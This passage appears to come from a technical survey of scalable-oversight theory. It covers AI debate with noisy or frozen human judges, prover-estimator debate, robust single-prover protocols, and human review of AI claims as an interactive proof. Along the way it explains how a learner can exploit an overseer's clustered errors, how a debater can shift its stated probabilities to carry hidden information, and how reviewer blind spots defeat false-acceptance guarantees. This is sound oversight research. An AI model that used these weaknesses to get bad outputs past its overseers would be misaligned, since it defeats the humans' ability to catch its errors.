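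For any fixed p below one, their algorithm finds the exact rule in polynomial time with high probability. When p is at most one half, it needs on the order of mn² questions on average, where n is the number of features and m the number of combinations. Bshouty and Eiron (2002), in *Learning Monotone DNF from a Teacher that Almost Does Not Answer*, extended the result to teachers whose share of answered questions shrinks towards zero, as long as that share stays at least one over a polynomial in the size of the problem.

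The proof depends on asking new questions. Once the teacher has answered "I don't know" about an example, the chance of getting that answer again is 100% rather than p. Angluin and Slonim handle this by adding every unanswered example to the proposed rule as a guess. The next positive counterexample then leads only to positive examples that the learner has not asked about, so the chance of "I don't know" on each is still p.

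Wrong answers are harder to deal with than missing ones. A small change to the algorithm handles permanent "no" answers to some positive examples, the equivalent of an overseer's false negatives. False positives, where the teacher permanently says "yes" to some negative examples, are a bigger problem because they make the learner remove features it needs.

Other rules can be learned exactly even when answers are wrong in both directions. Goldman, Kearns and Schapire (1992), in *Exact Identification of Read-once Formulas Using Fixed Points of Amplification Functions*, consider rules built from three-way majority votes, arranged in a tree, with each yes-or-no variable used once. To find out whether a variable matters, their learner measures how often the answer is "yes" in random examples where that variable is "yes". If the variable is three votes away from the final output, the rate is 56.25%,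 compared with 50% for a variable that doesn't matter. If 10% of answers are wrong, the rate falls to 55%, which a larger sample can still distinguish from 50%. Whether the errors persist makes little difference, since 50 variables give about 10¹⁵ possible examples and a random sample rarely repeats one.

Exact recovery is possible here but not in sorting, because a variable in such a rule affects the answers to a great many questions, while the order of two neighbouring items affects the answer to only one. Repeating a question doesn't help when the noise is persistent, so how much a learner can find out depends on how many different questions bear on the same fact.

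### When errors also cluster

All these results require errors on different questions to be independent or nearly so. Braverman and Mossel note that their proofs can be adapted to a weaker condition, in which each answer is right with probability at least ½ + γ whatever the other answers are. Clustered errors can violate even this weaker condition, because a few errors in one area may make the next answer there more likely wrong than right.

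Angluin and Slonim's learner succeeds when the teacher is silent on a random half of all examples, but it can fail to learn efficiently when an adversary chooses just a quarter of the examples for the teacher to leave unanswered. Suppose the adversary picks every example that has both of the first two features. If each combination in the rule includes those two features, the teacher answers "no" to all the remaining examples. Those answers carry no information, so the learner must rely on proposals alone and needs exponential time.

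Partial clustering limits how much averaging can help. If each pair of errors in k verdicts has correlation ρ, the verdicts carry as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. With Xin's correlation of 0.53, even a million verdicts would carry only as much information as about 1.9 independent ones.

Clustering also changes the search for an accepted bad output. Suppose bad outputs come in families of 100 similar ones and, depending on the seed, the overseer accepts a whole family with probability 1% and otherwise rejects all of it. A learner that spends its 300 tries on three families has a 3% chance of finding an accepted output. If it tries 300 different families, the chance is 95% again. With independent errors, a small variation on an accepted bad output passes 1% of the time, but here every member of the family passes. The learner can therefore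 exploit a mistake without repeating the same output, and a developer who blocks that output leaves 99 others that the overseer still accepts.

Some kinds of clustering are manageable. *Learning with unreliable boundary queries* (Blum, Chalasani and colleagues, 1995) studies a teacher who may give wrong answers about examples near the boundary between positive and negative, where a human judge might also be least reliable. It shows that several kinds of rule are still learnable when typical examples do not come from that region. Christiano's warning about optimising hard for human approval implies that training can break this condition.

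## Debate judged by a human whose answers vary

A central theorem on AI debate assumes that the human judge gives a new, randomly drawn answer each time, even to a repeated question. In sorting with persistent errors, by contrast, the judge never changes an answer, and sorting works because the learner can ask many different questions.

Debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a much weaker judge decides which one has won. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 for tasks that are too long or too hard for people to check directly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a legal contract, where one misplaced comma can cost millions. An expert would have to read the whole contract to produce one training label, but in a debate the expert reads only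 the passage that the two systems disagree about.

This version of debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem alone, and the judge needs far less. The two debaters, A and B, are the learners. The overseer is a verifier, a simple procedure that can query a human judge.

### One disputed step

The protocol is simplest when the human judge always gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose the task is a plan with T steps, some of which need human judgement. A carries out the plan and records the result of every step. B then names one step that it says A got wrong. The verifier looks up the earlier results that step depends on and checks only that step, asking the human judge at most one question.

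If A's final answer is wrong, at least one of its steps is wrong, and an honest B can find it by carrying out the plan itself. If A made no mistake, any step that B names will pass the check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5.3 that the honest side always wins and that the number of questions put to the human judge does not grow with T.

In their Theorem 5.1, A doesn't have to write everything down. A states where the plan stands halfway through, B says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half. Twenty rounds reduce a million steps to one. The verifier's work now grows with the memory the plan uses, but the number of human judgements is still constant.

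Both theorems treat human judgement as a function that maps each question to one fixed answer, yes or no. The paper calls these results a warm-up and argues that a model of human judgement must be random to be relevant to most real situations.

### The protocol for a judge whose answers vary

An oracle, in computer science, is a black box that answers questions. A stochastic oracle answers question z with "yes" with some probability p(z), and each response is an independent draw. The plan's final result is then random too. A claims that the plan ends in "yes" with probability at least two thirds, and B disputes this. They go through the plan one step at a time:

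1. A states the probability that this step's result is "yes", given the results so far. If the step is a question for the human judge, A is predicting how often the judge would say yes.
2. A and B jointly choose a random number between 0 and 1. Each side supplies a number without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop the whole-number part.
3. The step's result is "yes" if the random number is no larger than A's stated probability, and "no" otherwise.
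4. B may abort the debate, and should do so if A's stated probability is wrong.
5. If B aborts, the verifier samples the disputed step r = 192d² log 100 times, which for a question of judgement means asking the human judge r times. A loses if the share of "yes" answers differs from the stated probability by 1/(4d) or more, and wins otherwise.
6. If B never aborts, the result of the last step is the verdict.

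Suppose A states a probability of 0.75 and the two numbers are 0.62 and 0.55. They add up to 1.17, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.17. This is below 0.75, so the result is "yes". The remainder is uniformly distributed as long as one side chooses its number uniformly and independently of the other's, so neither side can steer the outcome alone. Without this procedure, A could state honest probabilities and then pick whichever results suited it. The protocol keeps each number hidden from the other side by getting the numbers from separate copies of the debaters that cannot communicate.

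The number d is ⌈150K⌉, which means 150K rounded up. K measures how sensitive the plan is to small changes in the judge's answers.

### The Lipschitz condition

A plan needs a limit on its sensitivity because small errors can add up. For example, a plan might consist of 100 questions and have the result "yes" only if all 100 answers are yes. The result is certain to be yes if every answer is, but if each answer is yes with probability 99%, the result is yes only 37% of the time. A debater that misstated every probability by one percentage point could therefore change the outcome.

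A plan M is K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if, for every input and every other oracle O′,

change in P(M ends in "yes") ≤ K × largest change in P(the oracle says yes) on any question.

K is 1 for a plan that consists of asking one question and reporting the answer, and 100 for the plan that needs 100 yes answers. For any plan, K is at most proportional to the number of steps.

This condition explains the choice of d. If A misstates a probability by 3/(4d) or more, an honest B will almost certainly notice and abort, and the verifier will almost certainly reject A's claim. The misstatements that go uncaught are all smaller than 1/d. The debate then proceeds as if A had carried out the plan correctly with a slightly different judge, and the Lipschitz condition limits the effect on the final result to K/d, which is at most 1/150.

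Theorem 6.2 concerns K-Lipschitz plans that end in "yes" with probability above two thirds when the right answer is yes, and below one third when it is no. An honest A wins with probability at least 3/5 when the right answer is yes, whatever B does, and A wins with probability at most 2/5 against an honest B when the right answer is no. The number of questions to the human judge grows with K² but does not depend on T.

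The proof supports a slightly higher figure than 3/5. It starts from two thirds, subtracts 1/150 for small inaccuracies in A's claims, and multiplies by 49/50 twice to allow for unlucky samples, which gives 0.634. Developers can widen the gap between 3/5 and 2/5 by running the whole debate several times and taking the majority verdict. If the honest side wins each debate with probability 60%, independently of the others, it wins a majority of 101 debates about 98% of the time.

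The number of questions is large even for the least sensitive plans. For K = 1, d is 150 and the tolerance 1/(4d) is 1/600, or 0.17 percentage points. Using the natural logarithm, as the proof does, r is then about 19.9 million. For K = 100, r is about 200 billion.

These constants could be improved. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent draws, would give the same accuracy for K = 1 with about 3.3 million questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, using a slightly different protocol with different constants, and they advise readers to trust the Lean version. With the published constants and K = 1, fully carrying out a plan that asks people fewer than 20 million questions would take less human effort than settling one dispute about it. In general, the protocol saves human effort only when K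 grows more slowly than the square root of T.

### Freezing the judge

The independence assumption is part of the definition of the stochastic oracle. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses the same model and states that responses are independent even when the same query is repeated. The proof relies on independence to bound how far an average of many responses may stray from p(z), and it needs this bound for A's estimate, B's estimate and the verifier's sample. The judge therefore gives a fresh answer each time, like the coin overseer, but p(z) may differ from one question to the next.

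To test how much depends on this assumption, we can replace the judge with one whose answer to each question z is fixed by a random seed. The answer is "yes" with probability p(z) over seeds, so on average this judge says yes to each question exactly as often as the original.

Theorem 6.2 still applies formally. Once the seed is drawn, the judge's response to each question is constant, so repeated responses are trivially independent. The verifier's r samples all agree, so their average is exactly 0 or 1, and the proof holds as long as the plan also meets the Lipschitz condition for the judge with that seed. But the answer the theorem treats as correct is then whatever the plan produces when this particular judge answers the questions.

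A plan might ask the judge whether a scientific study has a clear flaw and report the answer. If the judge says yes with probability 3/4, independently each time, the right answer under the theorem is "yes". If the judge is instead frozen, one seed in four produces a judge who always says no. For that judge, the right answer is "no", so the honest debater argues for "no", and the theorem guarantees that this debater will usually win. If the study does have a flaw, nothing in the protocol will reveal the mistake. The judge would say no even if asked 20 million times, so neither a vote within the plan nor a repeat of the whole debate changes the verdict.

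For a frozen judge, Theorem 5.3 is the more natural result. It also defines the right answer in terms of the judge's answers, but the honest side wins every time and the verifier asks at most one question instead of 20 million.

### When the debaters predict a different judge

The theorem gives the debaters and the verifier access to the same oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that, in practice, a debater would "query" the oracle by predicting what a person would say, using what it learned in training, while the verifier would ask human raters. This keeps the human workload down, but it requires the debaters' predictions to match the answers of the raters who settle the dispute.

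Suppose three quarters of people would say that a study has a clear flaw. An honest A correctly states a probability of 3/4. B aborts, and the verifier asks one frozen judge the question r times. The judge gives the same answer every time, so the share of "yes" answers is either 0 or 1. It therefore differs from A's figure by at least 1/4, or 150 times the tolerance, and A loses the disputed step whichever answer the judge gives.

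If A instead claims that the probability is 1, it wins whenever the frozen judge says yes, which happens for three seeds out of four. The frozen judge therefore rewards overconfidence. If the same judge settles disputes throughout training, A does even better by learning that judge's particular answers.

A fixed panel of raters reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose three quarters of the population would say yes, and the verifier draws its answers from the same 100 people, chosen at random before training. A's claim of 3/4 is then within 1/600 of the fraction of the panel that would say yes only if that fraction is exactly 75 out of 100, which has a probability of about 9%. The table shows A's chance of winning the disputed step for this population when K = 1.

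| Who answers the verifier's questions | A claims 3/4 | A claims 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A new rater each time | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |
| A fixed panel of 100 raters | 9% | nearly 0% |
| One judge who never changes an answer | 0% | 75% |

Tightening the check makes such mismatches matter more. Holland and colleagues show that A can shift its stated probabilities by just under 1/(16d), or 1/2,400 for K = 1, and still win about as often as if it had been accurate. The pattern of shifts can then carry information unrelated to the debated question. As a partial remedy, they let B challenge A's average deviation over the last N steps, with a tolerance of 1/(4d√N). Suppose the raters say yes 0.1 percentage points more often than the population that A predicts. With K = 1, A's claim passes each individual check, which has a tolerance of about 0.17 points. When the deviation is averaged over four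 steps, the tolerance falls to about 0.08 points, so A would lose despite predicting the population perfectly.

### Where the fresh answers come from

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher plans to search for studies, exclude any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. A carries out the plan and explains each step. A excludes one study, stating a probability of 3/4 that a human would find a clear flaw in it. B aborts, and the question goes to human raters. A wins if the fraction who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

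In this example, the randomness can come entirely from the choice of raters, even if each rater, like the frozen judge, would give the same answer every time. If the verifier picks a new rater at random from a large population for each question, the answers are still independent draws, and p(z) is the share of the population that would say yes. Asking one person repeatedly does not justify assuming independence, because one person's answers can remain dependent even when they are given months apart, as Ulery and colleagues found with fingerprint examiners.

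A deterministic reward model that replaces the raters is also a frozen judge, however many people supplied its training data. A language model that samples its answers does give fresh draws, but from its own distribution. Its p(z) is how often the model outputs yes, which may be far from the share of people who would say yes.

Polling more people reduces noise but not bias. Suppose the caffeine study has a serious flaw, but only one rater in ten notices it. Then p(z) is 0.1, so A must state a probability close to 0.1 to win a disputed step. A debater that correctly insists on the flaw and states 0.9 will lose. With 20 million raters, the verifier measures the 0.1 very precisely. The failure rate θ(z) is 0.9 on this question, which the theorem allows because it does not assume that θ is small, either on average or at any particular input.

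The theorem depends on the accuracy of human judgement only through the plan, which must produce the right answer more than two thirds of the time when people answer its questions. This requirement is modest if "right" means what careful people would conclude by following the plan. But if it means that caffeine really does improve learning, someone has to show that the plan still produces the right answer often enough despite the raters' errors, and the debate can't establish that. The paper leaves open whether debate can cope with an oracle that is wrong on a subset of queries.

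### Later protocols with a fixed judge

Most of the newer theoretical protocols treat the judge as a fixed function again. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of debate. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into subquestions so hard that neither side can find the false claim among them. For example, the debater might claim that a number has no factors in any of several ranges. A quick test may show that the number is not prime, so one of the claims must be false, but finding which one could take far too long.

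In their protocol, one debater, the estimator, gives a probability for each claim and does not have to find the false one. The other debater, the prover, picks a claim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The human judge answers a question only in the last round. The answer, O, is either 0 or 1 and does not vary. If the estimator's last probability is p, the prover receives O − p for saying that p is too low and p − O for saying that it is too high.

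This scoring is more lenient with a frozen judge, whose answer to each question is fixed. Suppose the estimator gives yes a probability of 3/4 because three quarters of people would say yes. A prover that knows nothing more about the judge gains nothing on average from either challenge. A prover that has learned the judge's answer gains 1/4 when it is yes and 3/4 when it is no, for an average of 3/8. A probability of 3/4 is therefore a safe estimate of a fixed answer as long as the prover can't predict the answer any better. The soundness proof likewise only requires probabilities that the prover can't tell apart from the judge's actual answers, on average over the questions. Those answers may be wrong, and the paper leaves systematic human errors to future work.

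The protocol also requires the honest prover's argument to be stable. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρδ, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is whatever the majority of studies finds. Then ρ is 4, because flipping a randomly chosen quarter of the favourable studies is enough to overturn the majority. The conclusion is then certain to flip, although each favourable study has only a 25% chance of being flipped. Stability resembles the Lipschitz condition, but it must hold for errors that are correlated in any way, including errors that all come from one seed.

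*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how little of a debate the verifier has to read. For an input of a million bits, it has to read about 20 bits, provided a debate can decide the problem efficiently at all. The verifier reads each bit without error, and the model does not include human judgement, which the paper lists as an open problem. The paper also considers a verifier that tosses coins to decide which bits to read. This verifier still has to read about 17 bits if the result depends on every bit of the input. Its randomness differs from that of a judge whose answers vary, because the coin tosses affect only which bits it reads, and the value of each bit stays fixed.

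### One prover and a robust computation

Debate relies on at least one of the two debaters being honest. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, do without that assumption by using a single untrusted prover. No such protocol can work efficiently for every computation that consults a black box, because the result might depend on every one of the black box's answers, and the verifier would have to check them all. They therefore consider robust computations, whose result stays the same when at most a small share β of the judge's answers change. (They call this share ε, which here stands for the average failure rate.)

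In one of their protocols, the prover first commits to a full list of questions and answers by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint of it. It then proves that the claimed result follows from the list. The verifier picks 2/β entries at random and asks the judge those questions. If more than a fraction β of the listed answers are wrong, the sample misses all of them with probability at most e⁻², or about 13.5%. For β = 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions.

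Robustness depends only on the number of wrong answers in the computation, so errors don't have to be independent. Suppose a frozen judge has a 1% chance, over the seed, of being wrong on each question, independently across questions. In a computation with 10,000 different questions, about 100 answers will be wrong, give or take ten. If β is 2%, the result is almost certainly the one that an error-free judge would have produced. A judge that is systematically wrong about some kind of question is more dangerous, because a particular task may consist largely of such questions.

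Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement because human judgement is error-prone. They suggest achieving it through redundancy, by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer of several people. Rephrasing changes the input to a frozen judge, and asking several people changes the judge, so either method can change the answer. However, rephrasing helps only if the wording caused the error.

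The protocol is much stricter about disagreement between the prover and the judge. The verifier rejects if even one of the prover's sampled answers differs from the judge's. Suppose an honest prover predicts people's answers, and each prediction has an independent 1% chance of differing from the answer the verifier receives. The prover then passes all 200 checks only 13% of the time, even though the computation could tolerate the differences. The guarantee for honest provers therefore depends on a judge who always answers a given question the same way and a prover that knows that answer.

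In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) define an oracle as a fixed function whose answer does not depend on earlier queries. They make verification more efficient by letting the verifier return the prover to a saved state and ask a different question, so that the prover can't adapt its answers to one another. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the judge was a small classifier that saw only six pixels at a time. The computation queried the judge on up to 67 million random views of one image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a given digit. The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries to check the result.

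This vote can correct some errors even when the judge always gives the same answer to the same question, because each view of the image is a different question. But if the classifier misreads most views of an image, the majority will vote for the wrong digit, and the verifier will correctly confirm that the majority voted for it.

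## A reviewer who may slip on any check: a guarantee without independence

In the debate theorem, people's answers define what is correct. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) instead study a person reviewing a claim whose truth doesn't depend on what that person thinks. The reviewer may make a mistake on any check. The paper's theorem limits the probability of accepting a false claim without assuming that the mistakes are independent.

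In the running example, an AI proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before the review starts, the organiser turns this claim into a fixed list of requirements, such as that one speaker's two sessions do not overlap. In each round, the organiser draws a requirement at random from the whole list, asks the AI for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. The organiser rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed. If the budget of T rounds runs out first, the organiser also rejects the claim.

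### What a passed check is worth

Suppose the list has 20 requirements and the schedule violates one of them. A check that the organiser carries out correctly exposes the conflict only when the draw picks the violated requirement, which has probability 1/20. The bound q is the highest probability that a correctly executed check passes a false claim, so here q = 0.95.

The execution bound c is the lowest probability with which the person carries out a check correctly, meaning that they record the result the check should have given. Take c = 0.95 as well. A false claim then fails a check with probability at least c(1 − q), and passes with probability at most

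q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.9525.

This formula allows for the worst case, in which every botched check passes.

The organiser keeps a running evidence value, M, which starts at 1. Each passed check divides M by q̄, and a failed check sets M to 0. The organiser accepts when M reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest probability of accepting a false claim that the organiser will tolerate. For δ = 5%, the threshold is 20. Each pass raises M by only about 5%. M is 19.5 after 61 passes and 20.4 after 62, so the organiser needs 62 passed checks for a list of 20 requirements. Random draws are inefficient because they repeat some requirements and miss others. Even after 20 draws, there is a 36% chance that the violated requirement has not come up.

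### Why the rule works

Suppose the claim is false. The proof has three steps:

1. Whatever has happened so far, the next check passes with probability at most q̄.
2. If M is now 10, the next check therefore turns it into 10/q̄ with probability at most q̄, and into 0 otherwise. On average, M is then at most 10. A sequence whose expected next value never exceeds its current value is a supermartingale. A gambler's wealth behaves like this in a casino where no game favours the gambler.
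3. M starts at 1, so its average at the end of the review is at most 1. M is never negative. If it reached 20 in more than 5% of reviews, its average would exceed 1, so it reaches 20 in at most 5% of them.

With a threshold of 1/δ, the same argument shows that the probability of false acceptance is at most δ. The last step is Ville's inequality. It covers the whole review, so the guarantee holds whenever the organiser stops, even if the AI adapts its answers to everything the organiser has asked.

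The organiser may also want to follow up on suspicious entries instead of always drawing at random. Zhang and colleagues allow this if each round keeps a fixed probability of a random draw. When half the questions are follow-ups, q̄ rises to 0.976 and the organiser needs 125 passes, because the proof counts only random draws towards the chance of finding a conflict.

None of the steps treats one round's errors as independent of another's. An earlier version, *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol* (Zhang and Sedoc, 2025), did assume independent rounds. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) summarises the earlier result: if a false claim gets through each round with probability at most q, it gets through T rounds with probability at most q^T. The new proof needs a condition that makes step 1 true in every round, including rounds that follow a mistake.

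### A conflict the reviewer always misreads

A reviewer who always reads 19 of the requirements correctly and always misreads the violated one still has an average accuracy of 95% on a random draw. But this reviewer passes every requirement, including the violated one, so if the budget allows 62 rounds, they accept the false claim with certainty.

The error in the calculation of q̄ was multiplying 0.95 by 0.05. A check exposes the conflict only if the draw picks the violated requirement and the reviewer then reads that requirement correctly. Here the probability of reading it correctly is zero, regardless of the reviewer's accuracy on the other 19 requirements. The table shows the same calculation for reviewers who never err on the other 19 but differ in their accuracy on the violated one.

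| Chance of catching the conflict when it is drawn | Average accuracy over the list | False claim accepted, with 62 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.75% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 21% |
| 10% | 95.5% | 73% |
| 0% | 95% | 100% |

All four reviewers have an average accuracy of at least 95%, but only one meets the 5% target. A stricter target does not help with the last reviewer, because the rule requires 142 passes for δ = 0.1% and this reviewer supplies them.

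The theorem's condition on human execution excludes such reviewers. It requires the person to carry out the check correctly with probability at least c at every reachable history of the review. A history includes the question drawn and the answer the AI has just given. The reviewer with the blind spot fails this condition whenever the draw picks the violated requirement, because the probability of correct execution is then 0, not 0.95.

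### After an earlier mistake

The condition can replace independence because the history also includes facts that the reviewer doesn't know, such as whether they botched an earlier check. A reviewer might be right 99% of the time when fresh, 97% when tired and 95% just after a mistake. Their errors are dependent, but they satisfy the condition with c = 0.95. The grader who gets everything wrong on one day in a hundred doesn't satisfy it, because after a mistake in the morning they are certain to get the next solution wrong too.

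A reviewer who resembles the seed overseer shows why the condition has to cover later rounds. Suppose they always misread and pass exactly one of the 20 requirements, each equally likely. In the first round, they are right with probability 95% whichever requirement comes up, but a misreading then recurs every time that requirement is checked. There is a 5% chance that the conflict involves the requirement they misread, in which case they always accept the false claim. Including the other case, the probability that they accept it is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95⁶², or about 9%. With 142 checks it is still 5.1%, about fifty times the 0.1% that the rule was meant to guarantee.

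This reviewer could still satisfy Christiano's failure model. The model limits the probability of error on every input, taken over the random draw of the agent, but does not require that limit to hold again after each round.

### What happens to true claims

A second theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the reviewer accepts a true claim. Let a be the probability that an honest AI gives an adequate answer, for example by citing the right records. If K passes are enough for acceptance and the budget allows K rounds, this probability is at least (ac)^K. If a and c differ between rounds, the bound is the product of their values over the K rounds.

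For the schedule, with a = 1, the bound is 0.95⁶², or about 4%. This worst case assumes that every mistake on a true claim leads to rejection. A reviewer who errs only by overlooking problems would accept every true claim. Still, the rule guarantees little to an honest AI here, and the guarantee weakens as reviews get longer. In the earlier version, as Sedoc and colleagues describe it, more rounds reduced both kinds of error.

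Repeating each comparison and taking the majority can reduce errors. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, assumes the runs are independent, but here too it is enough to bound the error probability at every history. If each comparison is right with probability at least 95%, whatever happened in the earlier ones, a majority of three is wrong with probability at most about 0.7%, the same bound as for independent errors.

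The organiser could also go through the whole list. Zhang and colleagues mention this option but leave its error analysis open. The analysis is simple for a short list, because the false claim passes only if the reviewer misreads the violated requirement, which has probability at most 5%. The table compares the guarantees for 20 requirements, again with c = 0.95 for a single comparison and a = 1.

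| Procedure | Comparisons | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws, one comparison each | 62 | 4.9% | 4% |
| Random draws, majority of three | 177 | 5.0% | 65% |
| Whole list, one comparison each | 20 | 5% | 36% |
| Whole list, majority of three | 60 | 0.7% | 86% |

For a list this short, checking every item is better than sampling. But a reviewer who always misreads the violated requirement accepts the false claim under all four procedures.

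### How an application could justify the bound

Anyone can find q by counting the task's requirements, but there is no comparable way to find c. Zhang and colleagues point out that a success rate averaged over people, rounds or tasks is no evidence for c. The bound must hold even against an AI whose answers are accurate but laid out in a way that makes the comparison harder.

The paper's simulations had no human participants. The reviewer was a second language model, with no prescribed checks or evidence threshold. On one set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong initial answers without revision, and 67% of the right ones. On a harder set, it accepted 32% of the wrong ones and 25% of the right ones. These figures show that a reviewer that is useful on one set of questions can be useless on another, but they are not estimates of c for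 a person.

Studies of human reviewers give reasons to doubt that c is high everywhere. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied tests did not catch. The share of participants who found and fixed the defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Many never ran a test that could have revealed it, which is a weakness in the choice of checks and so belongs to q. In 35 cases the participant did produce evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those (14%) they failed to recognise what it meant, which is close to an execution error. Confidence was a poor guide to whether participants had caught the defect, since those who missed one rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

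Participants' success also varied with the tasks they had just done. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive because the second figure comes from only six people.

A long run of passed checks may make the reviewer less reliable. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancers made up about 1% of the cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added ones. When six of them later read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed earlier, so those seven images were not simply too hard to read. The two settings also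 differed in other ways, since the later session was openly an experiment. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a laboratory search experiment with a similar pattern, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% as targets fell from half of all trials to 1%. Someone reviewing a mostly honest AI will also see few failed checks, so a value of c measured in a training session full of conflicts would probably be too high.

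Inserting known cases covertly, as Evans and colleagues did, avoids that problem, and they suggest making it a routine audit. But showing with 95% confidence that c is at least 95% takes 59 faultless results for each kind of requirement, or 1,180 for 20 kinds. This is because a reviewer with a 5% miss rate has about a 5% chance of getting 59 independent cases all right. Pooling the kinds would require fewer cases, but would again give only an average. Even the full set would not cover every way an AI might present its answers.

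Showing that the bound fails is easier. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 of the errors, and seven were missed by every system. Rerunning the same language models three times found no additional errors. The seven missed errors were all omissions, such as a deleted statement about preregistration. An organiser who finds such a blind spot can add an explicit requirement to the list, so that the reviewer has to look for the missing statement.

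Changes to the working conditions can also raise c. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, worked. They also produced more false alarms, and in the review protocol a single false alarm rejects a true claim. Another option is to draw a new person at random for every check, as in the debate protocol. The bound c is then the share of people who would read the hardest requirement correctly, however the AI presents its answer.

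The most direct way to raise c is to leave less of the check to human attention. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, a study of clinical trials of a worm treatment, found that typing data in twice and having a computer compare the two versions removes far more errors than checking by eye. An organiser could enter session times twice and let a program look for overlaps. The check would then fail mainly if the organiser typed the same wrong time both times. But if a program can read the records directly, it can check all 20 requirements, and the organiser needs neither random draws nor the AI's help.

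The theorem is more useful when a full check takes a lot of work but a random check takes little and is likely to catch an error. In Zhang and colleagues' example, an AI claims that C is the product of two large matrices, A and B. The reviewer picks a random list of zeros and ones, t, and has a program compare A(Bt) with Ct, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ with probability at least one half, so q is 0.5 instead of 0.95. With c = 0.95, five passes are enough for δ = 5%, and the reviewer accepts a true claim with probability at least 77% if the AI always answers adequately. The program does all the arithmetic, so the person has little to get wrong, but Zhang and colleagues still assume a value for c rather than measuring it.

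## A judge who is always wrong on a few unknown questions

A reviewer who always misreads one requirement can invalidate the guarantee for reviewed claims, however accurate they are on the others. A debate judge who is always wrong on a few questions raises the same problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues end their 2023 paper by asking whether debate can work when the judge answers some questions incorrectly. They expect judges to be flawed in practice, partly because developers often use reward models trained on a limited number of human judgements.

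The judge might be wrong on an arbitrary subset of questions of limited size, or on a random one. Suppose a plan settles a fact by asking three different questions about it and taking the majority answer, and the judge is wrong on 10,000 of a million possible questions. If the 10,000 are chosen at random, the majority is wrong with probability about 0.03%. Approximate sorting can tolerate this kind of persistent noise. But an arbitrary subset may include all three questions, and then the majority is certainly wrong.

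In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving proposes a way to handle the arbitrary version. Irving co-wrote the 2023 paper and works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Scalable oversight refers to methods, such as debate, that help people supervise AI on tasks they cannot check in full.

### A budget of wrong answers

Debate can't be safer than the full computation it replaces. Irving notes elsewhere that systematic human bias can make that computation unsafe, whatever debate protocol is chosen. The computation can overcome random errors by querying the judge enough times, but to overcome systematic errors it would have to find other questions that avoid the judge's blind spots. Irving considers this a demanding requirement.

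He therefore starts with a computation that would be safe if the judge made no errors, then assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ. Nobody needs to know which questions these are. Under this assumption, the judge can be a rule overseer as long as its bad inputs have a total probability of at most ε.

In the protocol, debater A argues that a statement is true and debater B tries to refute it. B chooses a set R of questions to reject, such that a question drawn from μ falls in R with probability at most ε. Whenever the judge answers a question in R, B may replace the answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, A can win if and only if it has an argument that survives every choice of R and replacement answers.

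Let E be the set of questions on which the judge is wrong. By assumption, E is small enough for B to choose R = E and replace every wrong answer with the right one. The debate then proceeds as if the judge never erred, so a false claim loses. This argument uses only the total probability of E, so it holds however the errors are related.

This protection makes it harder for true claims to win, because B can also use R to overwrite correct answers. The judge's errors and B's changes may together affect a set of questions with probability 2ε, and a true claim is only sure to win if its argument survives wrong answers on any set of that size. A claim may therefore still be true when A loses.

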